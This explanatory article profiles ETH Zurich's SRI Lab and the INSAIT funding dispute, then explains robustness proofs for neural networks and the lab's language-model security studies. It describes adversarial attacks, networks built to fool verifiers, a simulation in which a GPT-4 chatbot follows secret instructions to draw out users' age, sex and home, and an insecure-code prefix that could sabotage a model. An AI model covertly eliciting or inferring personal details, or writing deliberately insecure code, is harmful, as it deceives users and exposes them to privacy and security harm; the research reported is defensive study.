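# Martin Vechev's SRI Lab at ETH Zurich: verifiable AI and compliance with the EU AI Act

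## Martin Vechev, the lab in Zurich and the institute in Sofia

The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab is a computer science research group at ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal universities of technology. Its head, Martin Vechev, is a Bulgarian computer scientist who also founded INSAIT, a research institute at Sofia University. The lab studies how to show that an AI system behaves as required. It has published mathematical proofs about neural networks, experiments on the security and privacy of language models, and COMPL-AI, a set of tests tied to the EU AI Act.

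A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numerical settings. A computer adjusts these settings, example by example, until the outputs are right. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to follow instructions. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models.

Here, a claim about such a system is verifiable if someone who does not trust the developer can check it. Some checks are much stronger than others. A proof can cover every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. Repeating an experiment or rerunning a benchmark tests only the cases its designers included, so a model that answers every benchmark question correctly may still get others wrong.

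### From programs to neural networks

Vechev attended the mathematics high school in Sofia, then earned a first degree at Simon Fraser University in Canada and a doctorate at Cambridge, according to greentransition.bg's *Prof. Martin Vechev*, a conference biography. He worked at IBM's T.J. Watson Research Center in New York from 2007 to 2011, then moved to ETH Zurich. Much of his early work was in program analysis, which tries to establish what a program can and cannot do, without running it on every possible input.

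The news list on the SRI Lab website shows how the group's research changed. Around 2012 the entries concern programs for multicore processors and "synthesis", in which a computer writes a program from a description of what it should do. In 2014 the group released JSNice, a tool that learned from a large body of existing code to guess sensible names for the variables in obscured JavaScript. JSNice already used machine learning, but to study programs. In 2018 the group turned to studying neural networks themselves. It published a paper on certifying the safety and robustness of deep learning, and then released ERAN, a tool that analyses how robust a neural network is. By 2024 the entries concerned language models that contradict themselves and how an attacker can steal a watermark, the statistical signal that marks a text as machine-made.

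A trained network is a program whose arithmetic is fixed once training ends, though it has no logic that a person can read. A method that bounds everything a program might output can therefore, in principle, do the same for a network, and the lab's proofs are based on this. Language models are harder to verify this way because nobody has a formula for a harmless answer, so the lab relies more on attacks and measurements to assess them.

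The group has also worked outside AI. It built Silq, a programming language for quantum computers, and several tools that check smart contracts, the programs that hold and move money on a blockchain.

The SRI Lab counts six companies that grew out of its research.

| Company | What it works on | Acquired? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepCode | AI that finds errors and security flaws in code | Yes, by the security company Snyk in 2020 |
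| ChainSecurity | Verifying the security of smart contracts | Yes, by PwC Switzerland in January 2020 |
| Invariant Labs | Security for AI agents, which act through other software | Yes |
| LatticeFlow | Robust machine learning | No |
| LogicStar | AI agents that work on code | No |
| NetFabric | AI for computer systems | No |

Former students and staff played a large part in these firms. Benjamin Bichsel, who earned a doctorate in the lab, co-founded NetFabric and runs it. Petar Tsankov, a senior researcher, co-founded ChainSecurity, according to his SRI Lab page. ChainSecurity once found a serious security problem in a planned upgrade of Ethereum, one of the largest blockchains.

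Vechev co-founded ChainSecurity, DeepCode and, in 2020, LatticeFlow, according to the biography on greentransition.bg. Soon afterwards LatticeFlow raised 2.8 million dollars to help companies build trustworthy AI. The company, now called LatticeFlow AI, assesses AI systems commercially and developed COMPL-AI jointly with the lab. Vechev and Tsankov both co-wrote the COMPL-AI paper. The biography lists no current post or shareholding for Vechev at the company, so it is unclear whether he still has a financial interest. A stake would give him an interest in how widely regulators and firms adopt the benchmark, though it would not make the benchmark wrong.

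### INSAIT

The Zurich lab lists its companies among its achievements, but one of the complaints against Vechev's institute in Sofia was that researchers had set up companies abroad.

INSAIT, the Institute for Computer Science, Artificial Intelligence and Technology, opened in 2022. Its stated purpose is to do research, bring foreign scientists to Bulgaria and train computer scientists there. According to the newspaper Сега's report on the later investigation, *Прокуратурата се самосезира за непрозрачност на института ИНСАИТ към СУ* (2026), Sofia University houses the institute, ETH Zurich and its Lausanne counterpart EPFL supported its creation, and the Bulgarian state promised about 168 million leva (roughly 86 million euros) over ten years.

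The government's figure is slightly lower, at 85.1 million euros (about 166 million leva) for 2021 to 2030, according to Панайотова (2026) in *Държавата ще има свой представител в надзорния съвет на INSAIT*.

The amount of private money is harder to establish. Education minister Georgi Valchev has named Google, Toyota, Amazon Web Services and the phone maker Vivo as partners. Vechev says INSAIT has attracted more than 65 million euros in investments and donations to Bulgaria. That total includes investment in the country as well as gifts to the institute, so it does not show how much donors have given to INSAIT itself. A separate private foundation has the same name. Prosecutors, repeating a press claim, say it is made up of 80 percent of the members of the institute's management board.

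INSAIT is legally part of Sofia University, not a separate entity, but in practice it runs as an autonomous institute. Borislav Petrov is its executive director, and the press calls Vechev its founder, chair or director. A supervisory board of four oversees them. Vechev describes its members as world-famous professors and technology entrepreneurs from the United States, Switzerland and Israel. Until December 2026, neither the university nor the state, which had promised the 85 million euros, had a seat on the board.

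Research at INSAIT covers machine learning, programming languages, computer vision, robotics, quantum computing, cybersecurity and natural language processing. Doctoral programmes last up to five years. The SURF summer programme brings undergraduates from around the world to work on projects under the institute's researchers. The EXPLORER scholarship pays talented computer science students at Sofia University 36,000 euros over their degree, which gives them a reason to stay in Sofia.

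The institute's best-known product is BgGPT, which INSAIT presents as the first open language model made specifically for Bulgarian. Others can download an open model and run it themselves. Most language models learn from mostly English text, so speakers of a small language have an obvious interest in a model built for it. The Bulgarian business site Money.bg, however, called BgGPT and its chat application a solution looking for a problem, under a headline that listed a bomb and a turkey with mercury among the things BgGPT would explain.

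Vechev argues that INSAIT can help Bulgaria become one of the few countries that use world-class AI in the key sectors of the state. He calls the institute a strategic project and one of the country's most recognisable brands. Valchev, the minister, sees the real contest of this century as the one for talented young people. Both arguments support building a research centre in Eastern Europe strong enough that gifted students need not leave and foreign students have a reason to come. Vechev himself studied and worked in Canada, England, the United States and Switzerland.

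The institute's critics found a weakness in the argument. A country can pay to train excellent researchers and still see little benefit if they leave when they finish and start companies elsewhere.

### The dispute of November and December 2026

People had been asking about INSAIT's results for several years by then. In 2023 the nationalist party Revival asked Galin Tsokov, then education minister, about them, and he answered that the state was beginning to recover its investment.

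The new round began on social media in November 2026. In *INSAIT не е виновен за нищо, но държавата ще го надзирава по-добре*, published on Money.bg, Николов (2026) traced it to posts by Nikolay Raychev, a computer science professor who doubted the technical merit and real value of what the institute had built. Dobroslav Dimitrov, a technology entrepreneur, then raised the matter of money. He belongs to BRAIT, an employers' association for innovative technology firms, which also published an open letter asking for more transparency. Both men drew insults online. Vechev wrote that the attacks came from "cheap manipulators of public opinion, pseudo-experts" and wise guys.

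Dimitrov set out the case at length on 28 November, in an interview published as Mediapool.bg's *Скъпият мит INSAIT* (2026), or "The expensive myth INSAIT". He argued that the state had allotted the institute 168 million leva over ten years and that nobody could tell what it was developing with the money or how. Only 8 of its 39 doctoral students were Bulgarian, he said, and companies built on its research had registered in Switzerland and Britain, with no share for the Bulgarian state. He also asked about the private foundation, and whether an institute that works with the defence ministry and the tax agency might pose a risk to national security.

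The strongest of these complaints was that the institute had not published any accounts. The figure of 8 out of 39 doctoral students may mean only that the institute succeeded in attracting foreign researchers, as it set out to do. Dimitrov's argument depends more on where the foreign students go afterwards and who owns what they made in Sofia. The state promised the 168 million leva over a decade and, by the government's figures, had paid out about a third of it by the end of 2025, so it is wrong to say that the full amount has already been spent.

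On Monday 30 November, Vechev replied in Mediapool.bg's *NSAIT* (2026) that INSAIT was a public institution and that every euro it spent was subject to financial control. This did not quite answer the question, because the institute sends financial reports each year to Sofia University, the education ministry and the Swiss partners, but such control does not make the reports public. Two days later he said that the university had no practice of publishing figures for its separate units, and that nobody had asked INSAIT for them before.

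The Sofia City Prosecutor's Office opened a check that same Monday, on its own initiative, citing the Dimitrov interview. It assigned the work to the national police and gave them two months. According to a later statement, reported in News.bg's *СГП проверява има ли нередности с финансирането, разработки на INSAIT* (2026), the police are to establish how the education ministry funded INSAIT, which projects the money paid for and how the ministry supervised the spending. They are also to examine the use of state-funded research and possible security risks.

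Opening a check does not establish wrongdoing. The prosecutors said on 3 December that they had received no results and that any conclusion about whether a crime had taken place would be premature.

By then party leaders had joined the dispute. On 2 December Boyko Borisov, leader of the opposition party GERB, defended the institute, calling it the cherry on the cake of the IT sector and saying that Prime Minister Rumen Radev should stop his henchmen from harassing it (Mediapool.bg, *Борисов*, 2026). The next morning Radev told the cabinet that GERB activists were attacking INSAIT to wreck the government's plans for a modern economy, Панайотова (2026) reported in *Румен Радев*. He added that prosecutors who slept through hundreds of reports of corruption had moved in step with the attack. Each leader praised the institute and blamed the other's side for its troubles, but neither offered evidence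 that his opponents had directed the critics. News.bg takes credit for having raised the matter first, which is a reason to read its coverage with some care.

Between those two statements, on the afternoon of 2 December, the government and the institute reached an agreement. Deputy Prime Minister Alexander Pulev, innovation minister Ivan Vasilev and Valchev appeared before the press with Vechev. The state would get a representative on the supervisory board, and INSAIT would publish all its financial reports since its founding, as well as future ones. According to Фокус's *Пулев* (2026), Pulev also announced that INSAIT's leaders had promised to cooperate fully with the authorities and that the partnership with the state would continue.

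Nikolov observed that the ministers and the institute's leaders agreed to transparency but accepted none of the criticism. They also didn't explain how the state would choose its representative and hold that person to account, though they promised that the institute would keep its academic freedom. The same afternoon, Vasilev brought INSAIT into the national programme for AI in public administration. That makes the state a funder, a customer and a board member, which gives it more information but also more reasons to want the institute to look successful.

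Vechev and Petrov gave their fullest reply in a television interview, which Fakti.bg's *INSAIT отхвърли критиките за непрозрачност* summarised on 6 December. Petrov called the criticism a "multilayered attack" full of false facts. Vechev said he could not know who was behind it or whether it was political, and warned that it could damage trust in Bulgaria and drive away investment. They denied that anyone had used INSAIT's research to create companies, and said they would welcome a state representative if the authorities thought one necessary.

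They also gave two different figures for the money spent. Petrov told viewers that INSAIT had spent 15 million leva of state money in its first five years. Vechev said it was about 15 million euros, almost twice as much. Fakti.bg noted that nobody in the interview explained the difference, and *Мартин Вечев и Борислав Петров отхвърлят обвиненията срещу INSAIT* (Калоферов, 2026) lists both figures in one table without comment. The government gives a third figure, for money paid out. The table below converts amounts at the official rate of 1.95583 leva to the euro.

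| State money for INSAIT | Who gave the figure | Million euros | Million leva |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promised for 2021–2030 | Government | 85.1 | 166.5 |
| Paid out in 2021–2025 | Government | 28.6 | 55.9 |
| Spent | Vechev | about 15 | about 29.3 |
| Spent in the first five years | Petrov | 7.7 | 15 |

The most likely explanation is a mix-up between leva and euros. Bulgaria replaced the lev with the euro in January 2026, and both men used the number 15. Vechev's other figures also suggest that the amount was in euros. He said the 65 million euros that INSAIT had attracted was close to four times the public money spent, which roughly fits 15 million euros, whereas 65 million is more than eight times 7.7 million. This is an inference that neither man has confirmed.

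The government's 28.6 million is consistent with both figures, since an institute can receive money before it spends it. If the state had paid out 28.6 million euros and INSAIT had spent 15 million, some 13.6 million should still be in an account or set aside. On Petrov's figure, the remainder would be nearly 21 million. The reports INSAIT has agreed to publish should settle this if they separate state money from donations and money received from money spent.

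As of 6 December neither the police nor the prosecutors had announced any findings. The police have until the end of January 2027 to hand over what they collect.

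## Proofs that a neural network withstands small changes to its input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network gives a wrong answer. *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, Singh's talk on the SRI Lab's early work on the problem, shows an image classifier that labels a handwritten 8 correctly but returns 0 when every pixel is 0.01 brighter. In another example, faint noise changes a speech recogniser's output from "stop" to "go".

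To rule out such failures for an image x, one has to prove that the network gives the same class to x and to every image in which each pixel differs from the corresponding pixel of x by at most a small number ε. Such a proof is called a certificate of robustness. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so ε = 2/255 lets each pixel change by up to two steps.

Testing cannot prove that a network is robust because there are too many images to try. A picture in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels. Even if each pixel could only stay the same or move one step up or down, there would be about 10^374 versions. Attack programs search more efficiently than trying every version. The most common one, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly nudges the pixels in the direction that increases the network's error and pulls them back whenever they leave the allowed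 range. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust, but when an attack fails, the search may simply have been too weak.

### Following a whole region through the network

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot invented for analysing programs, checks all the allowed inputs together. It starts with a region that contains them all. After each step of the computation, it calculates a new region that contains every result the step could produce. This region may also include results that can never occur. If the correct class has the highest score everywhere in the final region, the network classifies every allowed input correctly. Otherwise the analysis is inconclusive, because the points that fail this test might be ones the network can never produce.

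In 2018, Timon Gehr, Vechev and four colleagues brought this method from Vechev's old field to neural networks with AI2, the earliest verifier on the lab's *Safe Artificial Intelligence* publication list. AI2 first turns the image into a region. With ε = 0.1, a pixel of brightness 0.2 becomes the interval [0.1, 0.3]. In each layer of the network, every unit computes a weighted sum of the previous values plus a constant, then usually applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. AI2 passes the region through the layers using a version of each operation that works on regions, then compares the possible scores of the classes.

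The shape of the regions determines how precise the analysis is and how much computation it takes. The simplest shape is a box, with one interval per unit. Boxes are fast to compute, but they lose all information about how the units depend on one another. AI2 could also use zonotopes, which preserve some of these dependencies because the values of different units share unknowns.

DeepPoly, which Gagandeep Singh, Gehr, Markus Püschel and Vechev published in 2019, records more. For each unit it stores a lowest and a highest value, plus a lower and an upper bound written as linear expressions in the preceding units. Weighted sums are already linear, so they cause no loss of precision. Only ReLU needs approximating. Suppose its input a lies in [l, u]:

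- If u ≤ 0, the output is exactly 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is exactly a.
- If l < 0 < u, the output is at most u(a − l)/(u − l), and at least 0 or a, whichever DeepPoly chooses.

In the last case the graph of ReLU has a bend, and DeepPoly encloses the graph between two straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph. DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower line if −l ≥ u and a otherwise, because that choice leaves the smaller area between the lines.

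Finally, DeepPoly takes the expression for the output and replaces each unit with its bounds in terms of the previous layer, repeating this until only the network's inputs remain. This step, called back-substitution, preserves the dependencies that a box would lose.

A network with one input shows the difference. Let the input x lie in [−1, 1], with h1 = ReLU(x + 1.5) and h2 = ReLU(x). Suppose the network answers correctly whenever the margin h1 − h2 is positive.

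With plain intervals, h1 lies in [0.5, 2.5] and h2 in [0, 1], so the lowest possible margin seems to be 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, which doesn't prove robustness. But h1 is 0.5 only when x = −1, and h2 is 1 only when x = 1, so they can't take these values at the same time.

In DeepPoly, h1 equals x + 1.5 exactly, because its input is always positive. The input of h2 may have either sign, with l = −1 and u = 1, so the upper bound is (x + 1)/2. The margin is therefore at least

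x + 1.5 − (x + 1)/2 = x/2 + 1.

This is smallest at x = −1, where it equals 0.5. The true margin there is also 0.5, so the bound is exact. The choice of lower line makes no difference here because the margin subtracts h2, so only the upper bound on h2 matters.

The lab put DeepPoly and related methods into its public verifier, ERAN. Singh reported that ERAN took 227 seconds to check a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions, while the rival tool Neurify took 921 seconds and the older Reluplex took more than 32 hours. The lab also tested ERAN on a 34-layer image network with about 967,000 units, which it had trained specially to make proofs easier. The network classified 174 of 500 images correctly, and ERAN proved robustness at ε = 0.03 for 114 of those, or 66 percent of the correctly classified images and 23 percent of the whole set. On a nine-layer MNIST network without such training,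 DeepPoly verified 29 percent at ε = 0.015. A variant that bounds several ReLU units together verified 54 percent but took 1,040 seconds, compared with 0.9 for DeepPoly.

### Splitting the problem into cases

A ReLU unit is only a problem for a verifier when its input can have either sign. The verifier can then treat the two signs as separate cases, and the unit is linear in each. With this split, plain intervals are enough for the example above. If x is between −1 and 0, h2 is 0 and h1 is at least 0.5. If x is between 0 and 1, h1 is at least 1.5 and h2 is at most 1. The margin is at least 0.5 in both cases.

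Branch and bound applies this idea systematically. The verifier computes quick bounds for the whole problem, splits it if they are inconclusive, and then splits only the cases that remain undecided. Once it has split every uncertain unit, each case is linear and a solver can settle it exactly. The method is therefore complete, meaning that given enough time it finds either a proof or a counterexample.

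However, this can take an enormous amount of time, since 30 uncertain units may produce more than a billion cases. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) notes that computing a network's exact robustness is coNP-hard. This means that no known method is fast on every network. In practice, verifiers work to a time limit and leave some questions unanswered.

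The lab's complete verifier, MN-BaB (2022), combines branch and bound with bounds on groups of units. Its strongest rival is α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign. The two have much in common. α,β-CROWN builds on CROWN, a 2018 method. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes CROWN as mathematically identical to DeepPoly. The Illinois team added a way to tune the bounds for each problem and a fast way to handle the split cases on graphics processors.

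α,β-CROWN won the field's annual contest in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and again in 2026. The organisers give 10 points for a correct answer and take away 150 for a wrong one, so guessing does not pay. In 2026 Vibecheck, from Stony Brook University, came second, and PyRAT, a French tool based on abstract interpretation, came third. Neither ERAN nor MN-BaB was among the entries in either year, so the rankings do not show how the lab's tools would compare today. The organisers, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, still call neural network verification an open problem.

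### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Better verifiers help little if the network is hard to analyse. Training a network on adversarial examples can make it more robust, but verifiers usually cannot prove that robustness. Certified training instead uses the proof method during training. For each image, it computes an upper bound on the error that any allowed change could cause, then adjusts the network to lower that bound.

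The lab's DiffAI (2018) computed the bound with boxes. Another group published the same idea that year as interval bound propagation (IBP). Networks trained this way are easy to verify but inaccurate. In *Certified Training* (2022), Müller, Eckert and colleagues found that most layers of weighted sums made a box 10 to 100 times wider. By the last layer, the box contains many errors that the network could never make, and training to prevent them makes the network less accurate.

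SABR trains with a much smaller box than IBP does. It runs a PGD attack to find a damaging change to the input, draws a small box around the changed input inside the allowed region, and computes bounds on the network's output for only that box. The method becomes ordinary training on adversarial examples if the box shrinks to a point, and IBP if the box fills the whole region. Because the small box can miss the worst case, the bound computed in training doesn't guarantee anything about the whole region. This doesn't weaken the final proof, because a separate verifier checks the finished network over the whole region.

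By 2024 many such methods existed, but their inventors had tested them under different conditions. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) used each of them to train the same seven-layer network, with careful tuning, and verified the results with MN-BaB. The table gives results for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. MTL-IBP, from another group, mixes the error under attack with the IBP bound. The last row comes from *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026). Its method, AD-CERT, also learns from a second network that has trained on adversarial examples. AD-CERT is built on the lab's code but was verified with α,β-CROWN.

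| Training method | Ordinary accuracy, ε = 2/255 (%) | Certified accuracy, ε = 2/255 (%) | Ordinary accuracy, ε = 8/255 (%) | Certified accuracy, ε = 8/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD attacks only | 88.67 | about 0 | 78.71 | about 0 |
| IBP | 67.49 | 55.99 | 48.51 | 35.28 |
| SABR | 77.86 | 63.61 | 52.71 | 35.34 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 | 64.41 | 54.28 | 35.41 |
| AD-CERT (2026) | 79.21 | 65.08 | 53.69 | 35.84 |

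The zeros in the first row mean that the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The networks may still have been robust. At ε = 2/255, the one trained on PGD attacks withstood strong attacks on 72 percent of images.

SABR improves on IBP's certified accuracy by more than seven percentage points at ε = 2/255, but by almost nothing at ε = 8/255. Some of the lab's own claimed gains also shrank in the comparison. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the best newer methods, MTL-IBP and the lab's TAPS, had a published lead of 0.52 points over IBP. The lead fell to 0.15 points when IBP was tuned as carefully. Progress since then has been slow for ReLU networks, though Melis and colleagues list a differently designed network, SortNet, that reaches 40.39 percent certified accuracy at ε = 8/255.

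### Why tighter bounds can train worse networks

All the certified methods in the table use boxes (intervals), the least precise bounds available. DeepPoly's bounds train worse networks, even though they are tighter. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same small network on MNIST with different bounds at ε = 0.3. Certified accuracy was 86.8 percent with boxes and 70.2 percent with DeepPoly.

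Their explanation is that training improves a network in small steps, each following the slope of the error, and with DeepPoly the error can jump. One example is a unit that computes ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x in [−1, 1] and an adjustable weight w. While w is 0 or slightly negative, DeepPoly uses 0 as the lower line and finds that the output is at least 1. As soon as w rises above 0, it switches to the other line, and the bound drops to almost 0, which can't be predicted from the slope before the switch.

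Some other tight bounds have no such jumps, but they depend on the weights in such a complicated way that training gets stuck in poor solutions. Intervals have neither problem. Jovanović and colleagues also proved that with a perfect training procedure, strictly tighter bounds would never do worse than looser ones, so they do worse in practice because training fails to find good weights. They tested five kinds of bounds on four image collections, which makes the pattern convincing. The cause is less certain, because they could not measure how much each problem contributed, and changes that fixed one often made another worse.

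Tight bounds also have limits that do not depend on training. DeepPoly and similar methods draw a convex region, one without dents, around the bend of each ReLU. Baader and colleagues proved that if a method does this for one unit at a time, no ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers, a very simple function, can get exact bounds on all input ranges. This is compatible with an earlier theorem from the lab, which shows that for any continuous function there is a network whose interval bounds are as close to exact as one likes, though not necessarily exact. That theorem does not show how to train such a network.

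The barrier remains even when a verifier bounds many units together. In an example from Mao, Zhang and Vechev, two units can output (2, 0) and (0, 2) but never (1, 1). Any convex region that contains the first two points must also contain (1, 1), because it lies halfway between them. The rest of the network computes the sum of the two values' distances from 1. The true minimum of this sum is 1, but it is 0 at the impossible point (1, 1), so the analysis cannot prove a lower bound above 0. For other networks, the error can be arbitrarily large. Mao, Zhang and Vechev proved that exact bounds become possible if the verifier splits the inputs into pieces, or if someone adds units that leave the network's function unchanged. This helps explain why the leading verifiers rely heavily on branch and bound.

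### How far the proofs reach

Provable networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones. The seven-layer network classifies 91.27 percent of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly after ordinary training. After training with AD-CERT at ε = 2/255, it classifies 79.21 percent correctly, and a proof exists for 65.08 percent. Each proof covers only small changes to one image, so every photograph needs its own proof. A proof also doesn't show that the answer is right, because a network can give the same wrong answer for an image and every slightly changed version of it.

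A limit on how much each pixel can change also misses some realistic changes to an image. Tilting a camera, for example, can change many pixels a lot. The lab partly addressed this by extending ERAN to rotations and sound. Singh reported that ERAN verified 86 percent of MNIST digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. The lab has also worked on certifying that a system treats similar people alike. Each extension requires a precise mathematical description of the changes it covers.

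Network size is another obstacle. The networks in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) include some with 166,406, 416,506 and about 1.05 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while large language models have billions. Some researchers handle larger networks by restricting the design so that the output can only change slowly as the input changes. LipNeXt, a 2026 design cited in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026), scales this approach to a billion parameters. The approach does not help with networks already built without the restriction.

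Even a correct proof may not hold for the network in use, because proofs usually treat numbers as exact, while computers round them. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) found inputs that broke robustness claims from a complete verifier that neglected rounding. The lab had already addressed part of this problem with ERAN, which Singh described as sound with respect to floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that computers use.

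In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue that this is not enough. They accept that DeepPoly's bounds are correct when the network is computed with exact numbers, but the order of operations can change a rounded result. In one common format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1, and hardware that works in parallel may change the order from run to run. They built networks that detect such differences and then behave incorrectly, and these networks defeated every verifier they tested. Such a network is unlikely to arise by accident, but a buyer who doesn't trust the developer has to consider that it could be built deliberately.

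Researchers have begun to respond. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) deals with networks as computers actually run them, in floating-point arithmetic, though its MNIST example has only eight hidden layers of 128 units. Ladner and colleagues tightened the rules on counterexamples in the 2026 competition. Earlier contests allowed a small numerical tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample to it could in principle both count as correct. A counterexample must now meet the original conditions exactly to overturn a proof.

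Even with better arithmetic and faster verifiers, these proofs would not fully address the main worries about language models. Images can be compared by their pixels, but comparing texts by their words is less reliable, because two requests can share almost no words and ask for the same dangerous thing, while adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning. Stability is also the wrong goal if the original answer is harmful, since a model that gave the same bomb-making instructions for every small variation of a question would satisfy the robustness property.

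## Experiments on the security and privacy of language models

The SRI Lab now concentrates on large language models and studies their privacy, security and reliability mostly by experiment. One reason is that there is no exact condition to prove. Another is that a proof needs the network's internal settings, which companies keep secret for many leading models. Outside researchers can only send text to these models and study the responses.

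Attacks on language models, like those on image classifiers, can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it is safe. Most of the lab's results are percentages measured on a chosen set of tests, and they may differ for other tasks or newer models.

### Inferring personal details from ordinary posts

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) examines what a language model can work out about the writer of any text it is given, whereas earlier privacy research had mostly focused on whether models repeat personal data from their training text. In one example, a commuter who does not name their city complains online about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4 concluded that the writer came from Melbourne, which is known for this manoeuvre.

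The researchers collected 5,814 public comments from 520 Reddit profiles, written between 2012 and early 2016. They spent about 112 hours recording what they could infer about eight attributes of each profile's owner: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, occupation, income and relationship status. They could use search engines and see which forum each comment came from, while the nine models they tested received only the comments.

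GPT-4's first guess matched the researchers' label in 85.5 percent of cases, and one of its first three guesses matched in 95.2 percent. It did best on sex (97.8 percent) and worst on income (62.5 percent), with location at 86.2 percent. Scores rose with model size, from 51 percent for the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters to 66 percent for the version with 70 billion. Staab and colleagues estimate that the models were 240 times faster than human readers, at a hundredth of the cost.

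The 85.5 percent measures how often GPT-4 agreed with the judgements of careful readers, not with facts confirmed by the people who wrote the comments, so a reader and a model that share a stereotype can give the same wrong answer. The researchers also chose forums where people were likely to mention personal matters, and scored only the 1,066 labels they were reasonably sure of, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for 520 people and eight attributes. GPT-4 therefore can't discover 85 percent of everything about a random user, but an attacker only needs to find the people who do give something away. GPT-4 might also have been trained on these old comments, but Staab and colleagues checked and found that the models had memorised only a few common links and quotations.

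The researchers tested a standard defence by running the comments through a Microsoft Azure tool that replaces places, names, dates and similar details with asterisks. GPT-4 could still infer the location in about 55 percent of cases. Its accuracy fell most on the easiest labels, from 85.0 to 43.9 percent, and only slightly on the hardest, from 69.2 to 61.5 percent. The models rarely refused to help. Google's PaLM models turned down 10.7 percent of requests, Anthropic's 2.8 percent and Llama 2 none.

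A chatbot could also draw such details out of people. In a simulation, one copy of GPT-4 chatted in a friendly way while following secret instructions to find out the user's age, sex and home, and another copy played the user. Over 224 conversations, the chatbot guessed right 59.2 percent of the time. The researchers avoided testing real people for ethical reasons, so how well the method works on them is unknown.

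Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) turned the attack into a defence in a follow-up paper, *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*. One model tries to infer the writer's attributes from a text and explains its reasoning. A second model then rewrites the revealing passages, and the first tries again on the new version. They repeat this until the first model can infer nothing more or they reach a set number of rounds.

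The researchers tried 13 models in these roles on 426 of the Reddit profiles, and had GPT-4 attack the results. GPT-4 inferred 86.7 percent of the attributes from the original texts, 66.3 percent after Azure had masked them, and 41.6 percent after five rounds of rewriting by GPT-4. It did about ten percentage points worse when it rewrote texts without the explanations. Precise locations were the easiest to hide. After three rounds, the attacker named the right city in only 1.3 percent of cases, but the right country in 46.1 percent.

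Fifty people also compared the rewritten texts with texts masked by Azure. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated the rewritten texts 0.89 for readability and the masked texts 0.38. For preserving the meaning, they rated them 0.73 and 0.47, respectively.

Some of the remaining correct guesses may come from statistics rather than from anything left in the text. If someone writes about which lipstick to wear, a model will guess that the author is a woman even after every direct reference to her sex has been removed. Staab and colleagues also acknowledge that their method guarantees nothing against an attacker who is more capable or has background knowledge, which matters because a post can stay online for decades while attackers improve. Both papers rely on GPT-4, now an old model. Newer models can probably infer at least as much, since accuracy rose with model size, though their developers may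 have trained them to refuse more often.

### Training models to write safer code

*Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) describes SVEN, a method meant to make language models write fewer programs that work as the user wants but have security flaws. SVEN leaves the model unchanged and puts a short series of trained numbers, called a prefix, in front of the user's text. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and another towards insecure code. Each is about a thousandth the size of the model.

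Vechev and He trained the prefixes on 803 pairs of functions, each showing the code before and after a programmer fixed a security flaw. In the code that the fix changed, training makes the version that matches the prefix more likely and the other less likely. In the rest, it penalises any change from the original model's predictions, to preserve the model's ability to program.

They tested SVEN on 18 short programming tasks covering nine types of weakness and checked the resulting code with CodeQL, a program that searches for known flaws. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of the model CodeGen wrote secure code 59.1 percent of the time. The secure prefix raised this to 92.3 percent and the insecure one lowered it to 36.8 percent, so an attacker could use the same method to spread a sabotaged model. On HumanEval, a test of ordinary programming, the share of problems CodeGen solved at the first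 attempt fell from 14.0 to 11.7 percent with the secure prefix. He and Vechev call such losses minor, but this one is about a sixth of the original score.

SafeCoder, from He, Vero and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation*, changes the model instead. It mixes security lessons into instruction tuning, the stage at which a model learns to follow requests. Each lesson contains a request, a secure program s and a vulnerable program v. Training lowers the quantity

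−Σ log P(s_t) − Σ log(1 − P(v_t)).

Here s_t and v_t are tokens, the fragments of text that a model produces one at a time, and P is the probability the model gives a token based on the request and the tokens before it. The first sum covers only tokens specific to the secure program, and the second only those specific to the vulnerable one. In one training example, the programs differ only in the length of the encryption key they create, which is 2,048 bits in the secure program and 1,024 in the vulnerable one. The first term shrinks as the model becomes more likely to write 2048, and the second as it becomes less likely to write 1024.

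To find more training examples, He and colleagues searched 145 million code changes on GitHub for signs of a security fix and kept those that eliminated CodeQL's warnings. After cleaning, they had 465 examples, which they combined with SVEN's data. They trained six models and tested them on 60 tasks. The models wrote secure code 59 to 70 percent of the time with ordinary instruction tuning and 89 to 93 percent with SafeCoder. First-attempt scores on HumanEval fell by 0.9 to 2.7 points.

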